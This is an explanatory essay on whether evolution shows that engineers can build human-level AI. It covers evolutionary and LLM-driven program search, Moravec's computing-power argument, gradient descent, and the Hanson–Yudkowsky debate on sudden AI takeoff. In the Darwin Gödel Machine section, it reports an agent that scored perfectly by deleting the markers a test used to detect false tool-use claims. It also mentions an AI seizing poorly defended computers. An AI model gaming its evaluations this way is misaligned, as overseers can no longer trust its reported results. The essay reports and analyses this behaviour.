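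Later experiments used evolution to design much larger networks and left the connection strengths to learning. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, began with 1,000 very simple networks. Computers repeatedly picked two at random, deleted the one that recognised pictures less accurately, and trained a mutated copy of the other. The best network correctly sorted 94.6 per cent of unseen small pictures into ten categories. This split between evolution and learning resembles Zador's two loops. But people supplied the learning method, and the mutations could insert ready-made layers that people had already found useful for images.

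*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed much of this help. Its programs started empty, and mutations added or changed basic mathematical operations. Each program had separate parts for setting up, making predictions and learning from examples. Selection favoured programs that learned to tell two kinds of small picture apart. The search rediscovered simple neural networks and the use of gradients to train them, then added refinements that researchers also use. The best evolved program reached about 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for a simple hand-designed network.

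This is good evidence that selection can find a learning rule without starting from one. But the task was tiny, and the researchers chose the operations and separated learning from prediction in advance.

### When the goal leads to a dead end

Selecting directly for intelligence could save a lot of computation, but it could also misdirect the search. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed how in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using NEAT to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. In the usual version of the search, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, so robots that entered them scored well, while the correct route first led away from the exit. Such a goal is deceptive because improving the score leads to a local optimum.

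In the other version, the program favoured robots that finished where few others, past or present, had finished, regardless of how close they were to the exit. Once many robots had reached a dead end, finishing there gave a robot no advantage. Selection for novelty solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit solved it in 3.

Novelty search worked because a closed maze offers few new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search with the usual goal. A search for new kinds of mind would have far more useless directions to explore than the robots had outside the maze.

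The maze result weakens the argument that selecting only for intelligence would make the search much shorter. A test that rewards every small gain in reasoning might favour designs that can't develop further, much as the exit score favoured dead ends. Human ancestors became intelligent while being selected for many other things, such as finding food, and some of the parts intelligence needs may have evolved only for that reason. A carefully chosen series of tests might avoid the problem, but an engineer would need to know which abilities lead to later ones. In the experiment that evolved the EQU function in digital organisms, researchers could choose useful intermediate rewards because they already knew what the function required.

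### Mutations written by a language model

Since about 2023, researchers have replaced random mutation with language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025.

A mathematical puzzle illustrates how it works. How many ones can a grid of zeros and ones contain if no two rows and two columns may cross in four ones? For a grid of three by three, the answer is six. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an AlphaEvolve-style search on larger versions of this problem. The steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out in general form, would be these:

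1. A person writes instructions, a simple program that fills a grid, and an evaluator that checks the rule and counts the ones.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and gives it to the language model with the instructions.
3. The model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, rejects it if the grid breaks the rule, and otherwise scores it by the number of ones.
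5. The system adds the best valid programs to the database and returns to step 2.

The database divides programs into separate populations, or islands, so that one successful design doesn't immediately replace all the others. It also sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. In Sewall Wright's theory, isolated groups of animals could explore different peaks for a similar reason.

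AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on roughly a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs when applied twice. Anyone can check these discoveries, but they come from problems where a computer can score a candidate solution quickly and exactly.

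The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues also presented in 2025, applies the same idea to the program that does the improving. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of programming tasks it failed, proposes an improvement to its own software and writes the new code. The system then tests the altered agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

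After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a standard software-repair test, up from 20 per cent. Its ancestors included some that did worse than their own parents, which a search that kept only the current best would have discarded. The language model never changed, so the gain came from better tools and procedures around it. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, one agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

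### Successors in 2026

In AlphaEvolve, the language model makes one attempt at each change and does not choose which program to change next. Most newer systems give the model more to do. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, which instead uses coding agents that can run the code, test an idea and correct their errors before submitting a change. Vesper still uses a fixed rule to choose the program each agent starts from.

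*AgentDiscover* describes another system, Meta-Harness, that drops this rule. Its agent reads all earlier versions and their scores, then decides what to change next. However, Meta-Harness improves the software around a language model rather than the solution to a scientific problem. In AgentDiscover itself, an agent runs the whole search for a solution, and a separate program checks the results. The system also clears the agent's working memory from time to time, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

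Other systems change what the model learns from past attempts. *GoalEvolve* (2026) describes ReEvo, which compares pairs of programs, turns the difference in their performance into written advice and uses it to guide later changes. Another system, ShinkaEvolve, filters out proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, a use of novelty similar to that in the maze experiment. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes GeoEvolve, a version for geography, in which an agent reads the code and its scores, works out what geographical knowledge is missing and searches for it.

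These systems depend less on fixed search rules than AlphaEvolve does, but people still choose the problem and decide how to score solutions. The surrounding software also matters a great deal. *Effective Harness Engineering* attributes AlphaEvolve's success to its database, varied prompts and staged tests as well as its language model.

### Why these mutations are not blind

A language model proposes changes based on the program, the goal and often the results of earlier attempts. These changes are far better than random ones, but any of them may fail, so these systems still need an evaluator.

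It can also make several dependent changes at once. For example, it usually writes a new function and the code that calls it in the same proposal, so it can cross a fitness valley that random mutation would take a very long time to cross.

The model's advantage comes from its training. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* explains that this kind of search relies on the coding and reasoning abilities the model already has, without training it on the problem. The model gained those abilities largely from text and code that people wrote, a source evolution didn't have. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are therefore strong evidence that selection can improve on what a capable model proposes, but almost no evidence that selection could produce such a model from simple beginnings.

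The older experiments are more relevant to that question because their mutations were random, but they achieved much less. None of the systems described here has evolved general intelligence from a simple start. AutoML-Zero, which came closest to starting from nothing, produced a program that could tell two kinds of small pictures apart.

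## Must engineers follow the path evolution took?

Engineers don't have to evolve intelligence in order to build it, just as they didn't have to breed birds in order to fly. Shulman and Bostrom describe a second argument from evolution that leaves the method open. They call it the argument from problem difficulty, and it has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
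3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Chalmers combines the last three premises into the claim that if a mechanical process such as evolution could produce human intelligence, we can probably do so too before long. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The second is false if evolution needed extraordinary luck. The third needs separate evidence because it compares two very different kinds of designer.

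### From evolution to engineers

The third premise depends on engineers being good at finding new methods. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the history of life can't support this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as engineers' own record. But if we expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, the argument is pointless, because we don't need to know how hard intelligence was to evolve.

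Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, supported the third premise by arguing that the number of possible designs constrains evolution and engineers alike. Suppose a device has 20 parts, each with ten possible versions. Trying every combination takes 10²⁰ tests. If a designer can perfect four groups of five parts separately, each group takes 10⁵ tests, or 400,000 in all, and working out how to combine the groups might take another 10,000. The result will probably be less efficient than the best of the 10²⁰ designs, but it is feasible to find. Evolution built in stages like these, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. Moravec concluded that an evolved thing can't be impossibly hard to design.

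However, "not impossibly hard" is a weak conclusion. The shortcut works only if a designer can test each group of parts separately, and nobody knows how to divide a brain into such groups. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years of trials. Having a working example doesn't guarantee that people can build another. Biologists have studied bacteria for over three centuries, and for nearly all of that time nobody could have built one from its chemical ingredients.

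Moravec also pointed to birds and octopuses, including an octopus filmed pulling the cork out of a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. Such convergent evolution supports the second premise, but it doesn't show how engineers compare with evolution.

His comparison with flight comes closer to doing that. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly, and within a few decades of the first successful aircraft, people had far surpassed them. But people had failed for centuries while birds flew, and they succeeded only when engines improved. Moravec notes that flight is extremely difficult without enough power for the weight, and that with enough of it even a roof shingle will fly. Evolution can show that intelligence is possible, but to predict when engineers will produce it, we need to know what they lack, which Moravec thought was computing power.

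### Was computing power the missing part?

Moravec estimated the shortage of computing power from human vision. The eye can handle about ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, on a whole image. Ten images a second with a thousand operations each makes 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the image. He thought better electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years and perhaps make machines equal to humans within the next decade.

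John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, seems to have written *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), since the file carries his initials. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also proposed a test: if speed were all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a computer understanding a single picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

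Hanson raised a related objection in Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about a later paper by Moravec. He argued that if a lack of knowledge holds a field back, AI's ability in that field need not keep pace with computing power.

McCarthy's test is fair for a finished program, but two days per picture is far too slow for finding the right program by trial and error. Moravec wanted faster machines partly so that researchers could compare competing methods by experiment. Later history supports him on this point. Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial neural networks were still very similar to those of three decades earlier, and that much of the progress since then came from faster computers. He also credited large collections of labelled examples and networks that learn which features of an image matter. Old ideas did work much better with more computing power, but they also needed a great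 deal of data, and Moravec's date was wrong by decades.

### Which of evolution's limits carry over?

McCarthy also pointed out that evolution can't reach every possible design. If some of the limits on evolution don't apply to engineers, the problem could be easier for them than it was for evolution.

| Limit on evolution | Does it apply to engineers? |
|---|---|
| Brains consist of living tissue | No. Chips can use materials that no embryo can grow, though they still need power and cooling. |
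| Every intermediate form must survive and reproduce | No. An unfinished program can wait on a disk for years. |
| A baby must pass through the pelvis, and its mother must feed it | No. A computer can fill a building. |
| Separate lineages can't borrow from each other | No. Engineers can copy code and read each other's papers. |
| Improvement is local | Partly. Training changes a network in small steps, but people can also redesign it. |
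| Earlier choices restrict later ones | Partly. Old designs attract tools and money. |
| Selection acts only on what affects fitness | In another form. Engineers improve what they can measure. |

Earlier choices restrict engineers by making alternatives expensive. Suppose a new kind of network would eventually be better but does 20 per cent worse at first, because existing chips and software suit the old kind. A company that has to sell a product this year will stay with the old kind. But a research laboratory can spend ten years developing the new one at a loss, whereas a lineage of animals with a 20 per cent disadvantage would die out long before that.

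Limited tests may be the more serious problem. A program can get a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did, whereas an animal can't fake having eaten. Escaping the limits of living tissue doesn't solve this problem. Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer who uses a poor test of intelligence will get programs that do very well on the test but may not be intelligent.

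### Can a machine skip perception and survival?

The third premise is also doubtful if human intelligence is too untidy to design. Human bodies are full of detours and leftover parts, and some AI researchers argued in the 1990s that the mind is probably similar, because evolution produced both. Thinking may rely on a large number of makeshift mechanisms that no short theory could explain.

Moravec's paper contains some evidence against this. Biologists had partly mapped the wiring of a sea slug's brain, a locust's flight circuit, and the early stages of vision in some vertebrates. The circuits were efficient and clever, which he explained by the energy that unnecessary neurons would waste. But a brain could still combine efficient circuits in a way that no engineer would have planned. The objection is strongest against attempts to write the rules of thought by hand. It is much weaker against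 training, because a person can train a network without a theory of how the finished network works.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a different conclusion from evolution in a 1991 paper, summarised on a University at Buffalo course page (*Brooks: Intelligence without Representation* (2003)). He wanted to start with simple but complete machines, such as robotic insects, that could sense and act in the real world. Many other researchers were dividing human intelligence into parts, such as vision and language, to build separately and connect later. Under Brooks's approach, researchers would add abilities in roughly the order evolution did, beginning with movement, vision and survival. He considered these the hard tasks, and expected their solutions to restrict what could be built on top. A robot built this way would need no detailed internal model of its surroundings, because it could keep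 looking at them.

The timing of evolution gives this view some support. Zador notes that the neocortex already had its basic organisation in the first placental mammals, about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. He infers that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add to a brain that already works as well as a mouse's, and suggests matching a mouse as a nearer goal for AI. However, the short time since modern humans appeared shows only that the step from an earlier hominin brain was small, not how far away language is for a machine that starts somewhere else.

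Language models learned to use language without first learning to walk, find food or avoid predators, so perception and movement don't have to come first for every kind of intelligence. Brooks may still be right about robots. Language models may also depend indirectly on human perception, because the text they learn from describes a world that its authors could see and touch.

The philosopher Oisin Deery argues in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* that a species' survival needs most fundamentally shape its intelligence, and that we should also measure its intelligence by them. Artificial systems didn't evolve to meet such needs, so their designers would have to describe what evolution provides or reproduce it some other way. Deery thinks it is unclear how they could do either, and concludes that we can't currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like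 the way animals are.

Even if this conclusion about the kind of intelligence a machine has is right, a machine could still solve problems as well as a person. Anyone who judges intelligence by what a system can do can accept the conclusion and still expect human-level AI. Deery's claim that designers can't supply an equivalent of evolution's shaping of the human brain is also less certain than it looks. Whatever that shaping consists of, each of us inherits most of it through a genome that holds at most about a gigabyte, so an equivalent would be easy to store. Finding one would be hard, and it's unclear whether training can do it.

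### How training works

Most current AI systems get their abilities through gradient descent, the method Shuvaev and colleagues used to find their wiring rules. A network with a single connection can illustrate the steps. It multiplies its input by a connection strength, w. In this example, w starts at 1 but should be 3, so that an input of 2 gives an output of 6.

1. The network makes a prediction, which is 1 × 2 = 2.
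2. The training program measures the error as the squared distance from the right answer, (2 − 6)² = 16.
3. It calculates how the error changes as w changes. The slope is 4(2w − 6), or −16 at w = 1, so a higher w will reduce the error.
4. It moves w a little in that direction. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8.
5. It starts again with the new w. The error is now 5.76, and after one more step it is about 2.07.

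A language model learns from text in the same way. It gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. The lower the probability it gave to the actual next word, the larger the error. The training program then slightly adjusts billions of connection strengths and moves on to another passage.

Calculating the slope for every connection takes only about twice as much computation as making the prediction. To get the same information by trial and error, a program would have to change each connection separately and test the result, which for a billion connections means a billion tests per step. Natural selection works with even less information. A population can test many mutations at once, but selection depends only on how many offspring each animal leaves, and that number depends on all the animal's genes and a good deal of luck.

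Evolution and neural network training both improve an existing design in small steps, so both can get stuck at a local optimum. Large networks seem to get badly stuck less often than small ones. With billions of connections, there is nearly always a small change that reduces the error, much as a population that can't improve at one site in the genome can usually improve at another.

Gradient descent is also limited, because it adjusts a network's existing connections but doesn't by itself create a new kind of layer or a new learning rule. People make those changes, mostly by trying variants and keeping the ones that work. This part of AI development looks more like evolution, except that people can plan ahead.

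### Is training more like evolution or learning?

Engineers call the process learning, which suggests a comparison with what an animal learns during its life. Zador warns that the word has two meanings. In psychology and neuroscience, learning is a lasting change in behaviour caused by experience. In engineering, it means extracting regularities from data and storing them in the network's connection strengths and other adjustable numbers. When a network starts with random settings, the engineering meaning therefore includes acquiring even the abilities that an animal would have at birth.

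Artificial systems and animals need very different amounts of data to learn. One system that answers questions about pictures needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked what something was every second, for 12 hours a day, would take almost eight months to collect as many answers. Children don't learn to recognise things that way, and many animals have far less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt.

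Language models need few labels, because the next word in the text serves as the right answer, but they need far more text than a person does. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would get through about 5 billion words in 80 years, whereas the largest models train on trillions.

This makes training look more like evolution, which also took an enormous amount of experience to produce creatures that learn quickly. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, and in this comparison that would be the counterpart to what an animal learns during its life.

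The comparison with evolution fails on inheritance. An animal inherits only compact rules for growing a brain, and then has to learn for itself. A computer can copy a trained network exactly, so the next version of a system can start with everything the last one learned. A network with a trillion connection strengths of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, about 2,000 times as much as the human genome can hold.

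Zador suggests that the narrow channel may nevertheless have helped evolution. His illustration is a number puzzle. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the nth number is 2n. But the rule

2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

gives the same first four numbers, followed by 42. A system that can use rules as complicated as this can fit almost any data and still predict badly. Restricting it to simple rules makes it more likely to find one that holds for new cases. A small genome may have restricted evolution in the same way, by leaving room only for wiring rules that are useful in many situations.

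Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with a nine-layer network that sorted colour pictures into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. A network generated from compressed rules 92 times smaller than itself got 76 per cent of answers right before any training, compared with 10 per cent for random settings and 89 per cent after full training. During later training, it didn't learn any faster than a network that started with random settings.

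They then gave the network a different task, recognising house numbers in street photographs. When the compressed rules supplied only the first layer or the first two, the network did better than one given uncompressed copies of the same layers. When the rules supplied the last two layers, it did worse than a network that started from random settings. Early layers usually respond to simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any picture, while the last layers are specific to the task. Compression therefore helped the network reuse general knowledge, as Zador expected, but only in the early layers.

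Researchers have had little success in getting such inherited structure from artificial evolution, and according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, they had not managed to use it to discover powerful architectures systematically. People designed the basic architecture of today's language models, and gradient descent did nearly everything else. Training thus serves some of the functions of both evolution and childhood learning, with more precise feedback than evolution gets. A limit on either one doesn't necessarily apply to training.

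### Language models as evidence

In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's abilities in language, reasoning or common sense. For language, this soon stopped being true. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), chatbots can apparently use language as well as people do, though whether they are intelligent in the same way is a separate question. Language models can also do more than repeat their training text, since those in AlphaEvolve helped improve on the best known answers to several open mathematical problems.

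They also needed only a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's estimate for evolution, and their developers did not simulate any ancestors. This is strong evidence that engineers don't have to follow evolution's path to get at least some of the abilities that make humans unusual.

However, language models learn from what humans have already written. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* attributes much of what humans have achieved to communities of knowledge, which language, and above all writing, made possible. Human writing contains facts, arguments and worked solutions that evolved minds produced over thousands of years, and a model that learns to predict it benefits from this work without repeating it. The computation used in training therefore does not include most of the work that produced the model's abilities.

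Any engineers who can build a computer belong to a civilisation with writing, so they will always have text to train on. When we predict whether engineers can build intelligent machines, we can therefore assume they have text, just as we assume they have electricity. But evolution's search began when no intelligent creature existed, and language models provide very little evidence about how easily such a search finds intelligence. They therefore support the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty better than they support its second premise.

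Test scores need some caution too, because a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training text. Using tests designed for people also means assuming that whoever can solve one kind of problem can solve related ones, which may not hold for a machine with such a different history. A system that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have seen the answer in training, but it could still be excellent at problems whose answers a computer can check and much worse at others.

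### Would machines rise as suddenly as humans did?

Our ancestors had ape-sized brains for millions of years, yet modern humans came to dominate the planet soon after they appeared. If modest changes to a brain had such a large effect, a modest change to a machine might have one too. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in their 2008 online debate about how quickly AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their posts.

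Yudkowsky expects a sudden rise mainly because of what he calls recursivity, the speed at which the things a competitor produces become resources for producing more. He thinks recursivity and the way early advantages lead to later ones explain why human brains took over the world. People used their intelligence to make better tools but could not redesign their own brains. An AI that was good at programming might go further and improve the program it runs on.

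Improvement that feeds on itself can speed up or die away. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. All the rounds together, however many there are, then take less than

1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

But suppose the first round makes the system 20 per cent better and each later round brings only half the gain of the one before. Then it never becomes more than about 46 per cent better, even if it goes on improving itself forever. We can't tell from feedback alone which of these outcomes to expect.

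Hanson doubts that a small group can pull far ahead by using its tools to build better tools, because people have done this throughout history. His main example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers in this way. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. His ideas could hardly have been better, yet his team never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

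Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would build on their advantages any better than human teams with tools. One case can't settle this, since people still did all the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also discuss how easily rivals can copy a leader. Hanson notes that the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, while the winners in the transitions to farming and industry were much less dominant. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. Chimpanzees could not copy a human brain, but an AI company can hire its rival's engineers and read their papers. Yudkowsky answers that competitors with different values have less reason to share, and that an AI that took over poorly defended computers could keep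 other AIs from using them.

The human case differs from the machine case in two other ways that make a sudden jump less likely for machines. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving offspring, so the ability to develop advanced technology could appear as a side effect after millions of years without being selected for. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, and they will usually notice and sell a weak version before a strong one exists. Much of the speed of the human rise also came from cumulative culture. Language models already train on the knowledge that culture built up, so they can't make the same leap by acquiring it again.

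Neither difference rules out a jump. Developers can be surprised by abilities they didn't test for. Machines may also have an advantage that human culture never had, because exactly what one copy of a program has learned can be transferred to every other copy, whereas people need years to pass on what they know and most of it is lost.

Self-improving programs offer a more direct test than human history does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents improved their own software, but the language model that did the rewriting stayed the same. To test for a sudden rise, we would have to let a system improve the model as well. Yudkowsky's account would become more likely if later rounds of improvement were faster or brought larger gains, and Hanson's would become more likely if each gain took more work than the last.
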